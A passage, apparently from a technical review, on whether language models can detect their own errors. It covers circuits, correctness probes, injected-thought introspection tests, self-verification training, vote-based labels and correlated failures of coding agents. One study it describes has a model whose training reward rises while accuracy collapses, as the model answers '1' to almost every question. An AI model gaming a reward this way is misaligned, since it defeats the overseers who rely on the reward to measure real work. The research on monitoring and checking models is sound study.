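| Model | Pairs judged correctly, wrong number in the sum only | Pairs judged correctly, same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
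| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The best checker in the first column is the worst in the second, even though all four models predicted the correct sum every time.

The researchers then reran the prompts with the repeated error, giving a few consistency heads the activations they had when only the sum was wrong. All four models detected many more of the errors. The copied activations were about three times their normal strength, so the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict, but it doesn't show how much they usually contribute.

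The models didn't use their own arithmetic because the circuits that compute the sum lie mostly in the higher layers. A simple classifier could read the correct result from the activations there, but mostly not from those in the layers that contain the consistency heads. In Qwen 1.5B, which has 28 layers, those heads are in layers 12 and 13.

Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activations from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated result and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit, the model is already computing what the second should be, so this gave the early layers a 3 to compare with the written 6. Accuracy on repeated errors rose from 12% to roughly 93%, while accuracy on the easier errors barely fell. Qwen Math and Phi-3 also improved a lot, and Llama improved less.

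Timing may not be the whole explanation. Phi-3 had some information about the correct result in its middle layers, which fits its better score on repeated errors. But Qwen Math also had some in its middle layers, and it had the worst score.

### Separate circuits with the same wrong number

Different parts of these models, in different layers, did the computing and the checking. This separation didn't help, because the check compared two copies of the same number, which agreed even when the number was wrong. Two humidity sensors with the same calibration error would agree in the same way. The check needed other evidence, and the only source was the sum computed in the higher layers. Feeding that sum back to the check made it far more accurate, though less separate from the computation. Structural separation is therefore of little use by itself, and a checker needs evidence unaffected by the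 error.

The repair worked because the experimenters had written the 16, while the model itself had computed 13. If the model had miscalculated and written 16 itself, feeding back its result would only have repeated the mistake.

A developer can get a computed answer into the early layers more easily by asking the model to write out a fresh calculation before it gives a verdict. The models in this experiment couldn't do this because they had to give their verdict in the next word. The results are a good argument against asking any model for a one-word verdict. They are weak evidence about larger models that reason at length, because reasoning models usually recalculate in writing before they decide, and because the tests used only sums of two single digits.

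### Whether a circuit explains the mistakes

Researchers usually look for circuits using prompts that the model handles correctly, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits found in the usual ways also reproduce a model's errors. Their main example was GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a bone to", where the right answer is Anna. The model preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 such prompts.

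The researchers tested one circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand and three that automated methods had found. When they replaced everything outside each circuit with average values, the circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so the circuits gave the right name on most of the prompts the model got wrong.

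Near-ties explain some of this, because a small change can tip a close decision. On science questions, which were tested with larger models such as Llama 3.1 8B, the gap often shrank when the researchers compared errors with equally close correct answers, but it persisted for the sentences with two names. The failure isn't universal, since one automated circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions reproduced errors about as well as correct answers.

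Zhang, Geng and colleagues then added attention heads back to the hand-made circuit at 63 positions. On new prompts, the share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Many of the newly reproduced errors depended on the object in the sentence, which should not affect who receives it. When the researchers made the added heads pass on information about a snack instead of the original object, the circuit chose the right name in 107 of 137 cases.

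This suggests that monitoring only the parts of a model known to perform a task can miss errors, because those parts may look normal while something outside them changes the answer. The study didn't test the circuits that check arithmetic. The explanation of errors based on those circuits is better supported than most, because Bertolazzi and colleagues used it to predict a failure and then found that failure.

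### Training a probe to recognise wrong answers

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as correctness, from a model's activations. It can be useful even if nobody knows how the model computes its answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open reasoning models. Five were smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the sixth was QwQ-32B.

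Reasoning models often reach several answers before settling on one. The researchers split each solution wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each piece, compared it with the known solution, and labeled it right or wrong. The researchers trained the probe to predict this label from the last layer's activations at the end of the piece.

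When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, the AUROC was usually above 0.7. It passed 0.9 for one 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a set of competition problems, though that test had only 104 answers from 25 problems. The probabilities were also fairly accurate, differing on average from the actual share of right answers by 0.1 or less in most tests and by 0.14 at worst.

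How well a probe transferred to other questions depended on how similar they were. These are the AUROCs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles:

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

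The probabilities transferred worse than the rankings. On AIME, all three probes were off by 0.25 or more on average. One likely reason is that about 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right on MATH but only 35% on AIME, so a probe trained on MATH would give AIME answers probabilities that are too high. A developer who sets a pass mark on easy problems could let through many more errors on hard ones.

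The researchers also found that a probe could predict whether an answer would be right before the model had reached it. Such a probe was right 65% of the time a tenth of the way through a piece, and 79% of the time at the end. These percentages are hard to interpret, since calling every answer right would have scored about 77%. An early signal could also come partly from the question's difficulty. A probe that only recognised hard problems would have a good AUROC but could not tell a right answer from a wrong one on the same problem.

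Left alone, the Llama model often kept working after its activations already indicated that it had a right answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested stopping it as soon as the probe gave an answer a probability above 0.9 of being correct. The model then wrote 19% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6%. With a threshold of 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and scored 88.2%.

This is good evidence that the model wastes computation, but not that it could have corrected its mistakes. Stopping early never raised accuracy above what the model achieved by itself. A probe that recognises a finished solution saves money, but a developer who wants fewer errors also needs to know what happens after the probe rejects an answer.

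### Truth, recall or commitment

A probe may predict correctness by detecting something that usually accompanies it. For factual questions, this could be whether the model is recalling something it learned in training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that activations mainly reflect such recall rather than truth.

The paper divides false answers into two kinds. An unassociated hallucination is detached from what the model has learned about the subject, like an invented birthplace for an obscure person. An associated hallucination comes from the same recall process as a correct answer. For example, a model might give Sydney as the capital of Australia because it has learned a strong, real connection between the two. Detectors that read activations worked best on the unassociated kind and poorly on the associated kind, which is more common on popular topics. Users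 are probably also less likely to check an answer about a familiar subject.

Another candidate is commitment, the model's readiness to stand by an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The answer's token probabilities, after calibration, predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. In Gemma models, activations recorded after the answer already encoded the later decision. Evidence from the paper's own probe, trained on short factual answers, was consistent with these findings.

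These findings are compatible with the results on mathematics, because working through a problem leaves many traces that recall doesn't, such as a failed attempt or two methods that disagree. But the findings make it risky to apply a probe developed on mathematics to factual questions. *Not One Belief* reports that Orgad and colleagues found that signals of truthfulness transferred poorly even among factual datasets. They also found that a model can encode the right answer while writing a wrong one, so in some cases the model has knowledge that a checker could recover.

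Confident errors are the hardest to detect. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites an argument by Simhi and colleagues that most methods based on uncertainty miss such errors. An AUROC calculated over all answers can hide this failure. If most of a model's errors are hesitant guesses, a probe that merely measures hesitation will have a high AUROC but miss the confident errors that nobody else will question. An assessor should therefore also calculate the AUROC for confident answers alone.

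### What the labels add

A probe has one advantage over a model that rereads its own work, which is that its training labels come from outside the model, in this case from the known solutions. On the simplest account of self-judgement, the evidence that led to a choice can't also show that the choice was wrong, unless the checker has learned how the generator tends to fail. A probe can learn this from its labels.

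Once training is over, the probe gets no further information from outside. Everything it has on a new case comes from the generator's activations, h, so the best score it can give is

P(answer is right | h)

and two cases with the same activations get the same score. Imagine that a nurse weighs some patients in pounds but enters the figures under "kg". Of 1,000 charts that produce practically the same activations, 50 contain this mistake. An ideal probe would give every dose a 95% chance of being right and couldn't pick out the 50. If the heading says "lb" and the model overlooks it, the activations may still hold a trace of those letters, and a probe could learn to use it.

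A probe that detects errors may still reveal little about the model because, as *Not One Belief* cautions, the probe can learn the task itself. If the activations contain the whole question, a powerful enough classifier might work out the answer on its own. This is less likely in the study of reasoning models, where many of the selected probes were simple linear ones. A developer can use a working detector either way, but a claim that the model "knows" it is wrong needs stronger evidence.

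### Asking a model about its own activations

A model might also be able to report on its activations directly. This is difficult to test by conversation because a model can imitate the many descriptions of inner states in its training data. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore changed the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed.

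To represent a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations at one layer while it answered whether it detected an "injected thought". A response counted as a success only if it answered yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

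Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, although a true rate of up to about 3% could produce that result. As a check, this would have a false-acceptance rate of around 80% and very few false rejections. Weak injections often went unnoticed, while strong ones made the model ramble about the concept. Success also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection.

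A model might say "yes" when asked about an injection simply because injections make it more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reported mixed results with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The probability of "yes" hardly changed on plain factual questions, but it rose by up to 26 points on questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, it changed more on these confusing questions than on the question about injection.

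Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the concept while the model processed an earlier turn and removed it before asking. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. After the model had read a document explaining how it might have access to its earlier activations, those probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The researchers also translated each layer's activations into words. With an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. A test of the output alone can therefore miss a signal inside the model.

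A prompt that works for one model may make another less accurate. The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Anyone who relies on such reports would have to test the exact wording on the exact model.

### The circuit behind a default "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how one model, Gemma 3 27B, detects an injection. The model answers no by default, and features in the later layers, which the paper calls gates, support that answer. An injection activates a very large number of other features in the layers just after it, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance. These "evidence carriers" suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes.

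Interventions support this account. Resetting the leading gates to their undisturbed values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' disturbed values into runs with no injection made the model report an injection in up to 25% of cases. Other tests count against the idea that the model reports some concepts merely because they push it towards "yes". For 23% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected a disturbance in either of two opposite directions, which a single push towards "yes" could not explain.

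The ability to detect injections appears only after pre-training. With pre-training alone, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, false reports fell to about zero after training on pairs of better and worse responses, but not after training on good responses alone.

The default threshold for saying yes also seems too strict. Removing the activations that promote refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false reports from 0% to 7.3%. A small trained adjustment raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in its training, without adding false reports. The low detection rates in ordinary use thus depend partly on how readily the model says yes, not only on how much evidence it has.

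### Disturbances and ordinary mistakes

A model that can notice an injected concept may not be able to notice its own mistakes. The circuit does resemble a fault alarm in some ways, since it responds to activations that don't fit the context and to many kinds of disturbance without special training for each.

But an ordinary mistake doesn't necessarily produce unusual activations. When the hospital's model reads 154 lb as kilograms, its activations are the ones its weights normally produce for such a chart. An alarm for unusual activations would have nothing to detect, just as a habitual error causes little surprise in the text. An injected thought about bread is unusual, but it isn't false. Lindsey warns that injection puts models in an unnatural setting, and that it is unclear how the results carry over to normal conditions.

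Detecting slips is more promising. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to say it had meant the word. It was apparently comparing the word in its answer with what it had been about to write, much as people's brains seem to compare an action with the one they intended. Such a comparison could catch an unlucky sample, where the model writes a word it had thought unlikely. It would not catch an error like 308 mg, which the model meant to write.

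A direct test would measure the gates' activity when a model makes its own mistakes and when it correctly answers equally difficult questions. If the gates were less active when the answer was wrong, the circuit would carry some information about ordinary errors. Without such a result, a developer who can access the activations has better reason to train a probe on labelled examples of the model's own errors than to ask the model whether anything seems wrong.

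## Training a model to check its own work

A probe learns from labelled examples of a model's errors without changing the model. Developers can also use such examples to adjust the model's weights so that it judges its own answers better.

### Rewarding the right verdict

For *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. In ordinary training, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program compares each final answer with an answer key, and reinforcement learning makes the better solutions more likely.

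To train the model to check its answers, the researchers instead used the program's result as a label. They showed the model a problem with one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and rewarded the model if its verdict matched the label. It got no reward for solving the problems. Each batch contained as many right answers as wrong ones, because a model that is usually wrong could otherwise earn rewards by rejecting everything. The answers always came from the current version of the model, so the labels covered the errors it was making at that point in training.

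The researchers then had the models judge solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the share of right verdicts:

| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check answers. The results for the two smaller models fit that conclusion, but the 7B model learned almost as much about checking from training on solving as from training on checking. The paper also reports that the models became much better at judging their own solutions, but the table can't show this. It also doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

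More surprisingly, the models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve. Over six benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 38.4% after training to check and 38.9% after training to solve, and the version trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens. The comparison is less impressive for the smallest model, because training to solve had barely improved it. Its majority-vote accuracy on MATH500 was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check.

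Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 7B model its best average, 40.3%. Mixing both into every training step gave 37.2%, which is worse than training the model only to solve problems.

To test whether the trained models catch errors as they work, the researchers had GPT-4.1 turn the 7B model's solutions to 1,545 problems into unfinished solutions containing mistakes. Models trained to check solutions recovered from the mistakes clearly more often than untrained models did, while training to solve problems barely helped. As in the earlier experiments with altered reasoning, the errors were planted rather than the model's own.

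The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the researchers discarded problems where all eight were wrong because they considered them too hard to teach the model much. But a model with a habitual error, such as misreading every chart with a certain layout, will also get all eight answers wrong. The training therefore leaves out many of the errors that a self-check is most likely to miss. A builder could keep some of these problems, at least those where the model knows enough to recognise the mistake. Chen and colleagues tested only models of up to 7B parameters, and only on mathematics, so the gains may not carry over to frontier models or to medical charts.

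### A proof checker with its own checker

An answer key is little use for proofs, where a correct conclusion can follow from bad reasoning. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues had mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They trained a checker to list a proof's flaws and predict its score, with the reward

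reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

A checker trained this way can still give a bad proof the right score but justify that score with invented flaws. The experts therefore also rated the checker's critiques, and the researchers trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the first checker's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Since the meta-verifier supplied these ratings, some of the rise may come from critiques it overrates rather than from better ones.

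The model that wrote the proofs had a familiar weakness. When asked to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate checker easily found flaws. The researchers changed its reward to

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment score is high if the model's own score for the proof is close to the checker's and the meta-verifier rates the critique highly. An accurate assessment always raises the reward, but a better proof raises it more. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model rates it worthless and explains why, and nothing if the model rates it perfect. A perfect proof earns 1 if the model rates it perfect and 0.76 if the model rates it worthless.

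In the end, a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. Experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. On problems it didn't fully solve, it could usually identify the real flaws in its proofs. This is good evidence that training can make a self-check useful without any structural independence. The search took a lot of computation, since it started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each. The paper's evidence that repeated revision improves proofs is weaker, because the researchers measured the improvement with their own checker.

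### A theorem about producing and judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a connection between producing valid outputs and recognising them. It concerns base models, which have had only pre-training. Sort all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Now set a classification test in which half the examples are valid text from the training distribution and half are random picks from E, each error being equally likely. The classifier accepts an output if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

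share of the model's outputs that are wrong ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of training text that clears the threshold and the share of the model's own outputs that do.

The proof starts from the test being half valid and half wrong, so twice the classification error rate equals the share of valid text that the classifier rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces accepted errors at least as often as they turn up among random picks from E. The rejected valid text lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model's own outputs must fall below it about as often as valid text does. The valid outputs below the threshold have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest of the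 outputs below it are errors.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". In the version of the theorem for questions, the |V|/|E| term is then 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and δ is one percentage point, at least 18% of the model's answers are wrong.

So a calibrated base model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will state false ones. But the theorem doesn't show that a model that can tell them apart will avoid stating false ones. With a perfect classifier, the lower bound on the share of wrong outputs is a negative number, so any share satisfies it. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why training the Qwen models to check improved their solving.

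It is also weak evidence of how well a model judges its own answers. The errors in the test are random, and the model would almost never write most of them. The model could reject nearly all of these and still accept the few errors it actually makes. The classifier in the proof would do this, because it accepts any answer to which the model assigns a high probability. If the hospital's model gives 308 mg a probability of 90%, the classifier accepts it. A model that gives its verdict in words may do better, since it can work through the problem again before deciding.

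Kalai and colleagues accept that a model can avoid errors by answering "I don't know", although a model that never errs will be badly calibrated in the sense of δ. Reinforcement learning can also disturb calibration, which weakens the bound for the models that most people use. The researchers blame part of the remaining problem on grading, because most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for wrong answers. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

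### What "wait" does in long reasoning

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that this apparent checking rarely changes the answer. They located every candidate answer in the solutions of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, and compared each with the next. In over 90% of cases, the reflection between two candidates left the answer unchanged. The share of reflections that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. Everything after the first candidate took up 17–48% of the tokens and added 1.4–3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

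A gain of a few percentage points can mean that reflection fixed a sizable share of the errors. If the first answer is right 80% of the time and reflection adds three points, it has fixed at least 15% of the errors. A model that is usually right would be expected to confirm most of its answers, so the share of wrong answers it fixes is more informative than the share of checks that change something.

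*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked at checks of intermediate results as well. The researchers used GPT-5 to label each step in the reasoning of four models, and reflection often made up a third or more of the steps. In Qwen3-8B, about half of the reflective steps were rechecks of earlier results, and 85–95% of these rechecks confirmed the result. The researchers then interrupted rechecks in three models by inserting a sentence saying that no further checking was necessary.

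| Model | Change in accuracy, all detected rechecks suppressed | Change in accuracy, only unpromising rechecks suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | +0.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 points | −0.9 points |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | +0.6 points |

For each new recheck, the system looked up 30 similar ones from earlier problems and suppressed the new one as unpromising if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. This shortened the reasoning by 8–9% on average. The losses in the middle column suggest that a minority of rechecks catch errors, and the right-hand column suggests that earlier rechecks can help identify which ones.

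Some of the checks a model writes out have almost no effect on its answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed numbers in a model's reasoning and measured how much this affected the probability of its final answer. In Kimi-K2.6, one of the newer models tested, over 30% of the steps on MATH problems had almost no influence. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier figures but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave a wrong answer.

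Words such as "wait" and "hmm" are also a poor guide to whether a model is checking its work. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked these and similar words in two small reasoning models. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 66.0% on a set of general reasoning tasks and fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on school mathematics. The models could still check their work using other words. The limit of 4,096 tokens per answer may have favoured the shorter answers written without the blocked words.

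When a model reconsiders an answer, it can reflect real uncertainty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B and found that backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the model's expected answer shifted a lot. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) examined over a million solutions and found that changes of approach midway were rare and seldom improved accuracy. Both findings can be true, because a model may be unsure and still not find the right answer. In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's experiments, prompting a model to reconsider when it was uncertain did reliably improve accuracy. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the answer's probability jumps, when the model is still rethinking, from one that comes afterwards, when it is mostly double-checking.

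Kang and colleagues cut solutions off after the first, second and up to the sixth candidate answer, then trained two models on them, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Training on the longest solutions gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and better correction for 0.3. The examples of checking seem to have taught these models to solve problems more than to catch their mistakes.

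### Where the labels come from

Training with an answer key can make a self-check more statistically independent of the generator, although both still use the same weights. As with a probe, the labels add outside information only during training.

Answer keys are expensive, so some developers use the model's majority answer as the label. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over 63 independent samples will be right about 95% of the time, so the label is more accurate than a single answer. On another such question, where the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote will be right about 5% of the time. Taking more samples makes the label more consistent on both questions, but on the second it also makes the label more likely to be wrong.

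This helps explain why such training can raise accuracy at first and then ruin it, a pattern that the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the majority answer is wrong, training rewards the samples that agree with it, which makes that answer more common in the next vote. The paper also found that wrong majorities are much more frequent on harder benchmarks.

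*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed this process in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The average training reward rose from 1.35 to almost 2.0 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every question, which was correct for about 2.4% of them. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one of the models tested, a small one specialised in mathematics, remained stable during long training on majority votes.

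These experiments rewarded answers rather than verdicts, but rewarding a verdict for agreeing with the majority has the same flaw. If nine out of ten readings of the chart give 308 mg, the model is rewarded for approving 308 mg, even if that reading is wrong. The outcome isn't always bad. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when votes can replace an answer key. It looks at whether the differences between vote-based and key-based rewards share a common component across a batch of questions. Scattered mistakes in the labels may largely cancel out, while a shared mistake pushes the model in the same direction every time.

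An assessor can first ask whether a label would change if the right answer were different but the model's outputs stayed the same. A label from an answer key, an expert or a scale would change, but one from a vote among the model's outputs would not, so the vote adds no new information about the world.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is harder to classify because experts labelled its first proofs, but the checker labelled new proofs automatically in the last two rounds of training. A proof got a score of 1 if repeated checks found no valid flaw, so proofs with flaws that the checker habitually missed would have entered the training data as correct. The researchers compared these labels with experts' judgements and report good agreement. An assessor should ask to see that comparison for the proofs that passed every automatic check, because an error shared by all the checks would be hidden there.

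If training records show the reward and the agreement among samples rising while accuracy on separately labelled questions stalls or falls, the model is learning to agree with itself. The most direct test needs a modest set of questions with outside labels that the developer kept out of training. The assessor picks the questions that the model's majority answer got wrong before training, then has the old and new versions judge those same wrong answers. Useful training should lower the false-acceptance rate. If the rate has gone up, the training has entrenched the error, even if average accuracy has improved.

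## Measuring whether generator and checker fail together

A checker may pass many of a generator's errors because it is lenient towards everything, because the errors are hard for anyone to catch, or because it shares the tendency that produced them. The number of missed errors alone doesn't show which. Software engineers began to separate these causes in the 1980s, when they hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program.

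### The price of correlated failures

Suppose a generator and a checker each fail on 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, they fail together on 10% of 10%, or 1%. In general, two processes with the same failure rate p fail together at the rate

P(both fail) = p² + φ × p(1 − p)

where φ (phi) is the correlation between the two failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both processes always fail on the same cases. With φ at 0.5, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The formula is just the definition of correlation, rearranged.

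The checker still fails on only 10% of all cases, but it now fails on 55% of the cases that the generator gets wrong.

This φ is a correlation between failures, whereas the ρ in the model of human self-judgement was a correlation between the noise in two samples of evidence. In that model, a ρ of 0.5 corresponds to a φ of a little under 0.3.

### Why separate teams still fail together

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side and vote on each output. If the versions failed independently, a system of three fairly reliable ones would be very reliable.

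Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why this is too much to hope for. Let θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a particular case. Some cases are harder than others, so θ varies. Two teams that work separately both fail on a given case with probability θ², and averaging over all cases gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average over cases and Var the variance. The second step uses the definition of variance. If every case is equally hard, the variance is zero and the teams fail independently. Otherwise they fail together more often than independence predicts, even if they share no ideas.

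Suppose every version fails half the time on one-fifth of cases, the hard ones, and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 10% of all cases. Even if two versions fail independently within the hard cases, they fail together on a quarter of them. That is 5% of all cases, instead of the 1% expected if their failures were independent across all cases.

The two versions of the misread chart are the extreme cases. With random slips, θ was 0.05 for every chart, so its variance was zero. When the troublesome layout caused the errors, θ was 1 for charts with that layout and 0 for the others.

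Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the result to versions that come from different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both methods. It is negative if the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and then the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, a model might misread only crowded charts, while a script that finds each field by its position on the page fails only on unusual layouts. If no crowded chart has an unusual layout, the two never fail together.

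Covariance between the generator's and checker's failures can raise their joint failure rate much more than it can lower it. If each fails 10% of the time, they fail together 1% of the time when their failures are independent. Negative covariance can lower that rate to zero, while positive covariance can raise it to 10%.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. They counted the inputs on which two or more programs failed and compared this with the number expected if the programs failed independently, given each one's failure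 rate. The actual count was too high for chance to explain. A later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, many of them in geometric calculations.

Defenders of N-version programming objected that the experiment was a poor test of the method because students wrote a small program without the method's full set of development rules. Knight and Leveson published a reply in 1990. The objection is a fair reason not to assume that professional projects would have the same amount of overlap in failures. But the experiment still shows that keeping programmers apart is not enough to make their failures independent.

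The prediction they tested also treats all inputs as equally hard. Rejecting it therefore doesn't show whether the programmers made the same mistakes or only failed on the same hard inputs. Both are equally bad for someone who relies on the vote.

Hatton later argued that having several versions can still be worthwhile even when their failures are correlated. They can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but less often than one version fails alone.

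### The same task for coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, running 23 models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

On a million random inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Using different agents did not reliably reduce shared failures. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

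Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains the points. The same error appeared in all three languages.

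The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this reduction strong evidence for N-version programming with agents.

The averages make the method look somewhat better than it is. One program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average would be about 173, so much of the improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program.

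About 68% of the groups of three programs never failed. The other groups failed on 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419, so nearly all of them must have failed on almost the same inputs. Voting completely removed a mistake that only one program contained, but it had almost no effect when two programs shared the mistake, because they outvoted the third even if it was flawless.

### Counting overlap in programs from twelve models

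The agents' results come from a single task. Nogueira and colleagues used 224 problems from programming contests, and measured overlap separately for each pair of programs. Suppose a problem has T tests, and programs i and j fail F_i and F_j of them. If the failures fall on random tests, the expected number of shared failures is

E = F_i × F_j / T

They compare this with the observed number, O, by calculating

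Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F_i F_j (T − F_i)(T − F_j) / (T²(T − 1))

V is the variance expected by chance. If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance, with a variance of 0.49. If they fail the same three tests, Z is (3 − 0.9)/0.7, or 3.

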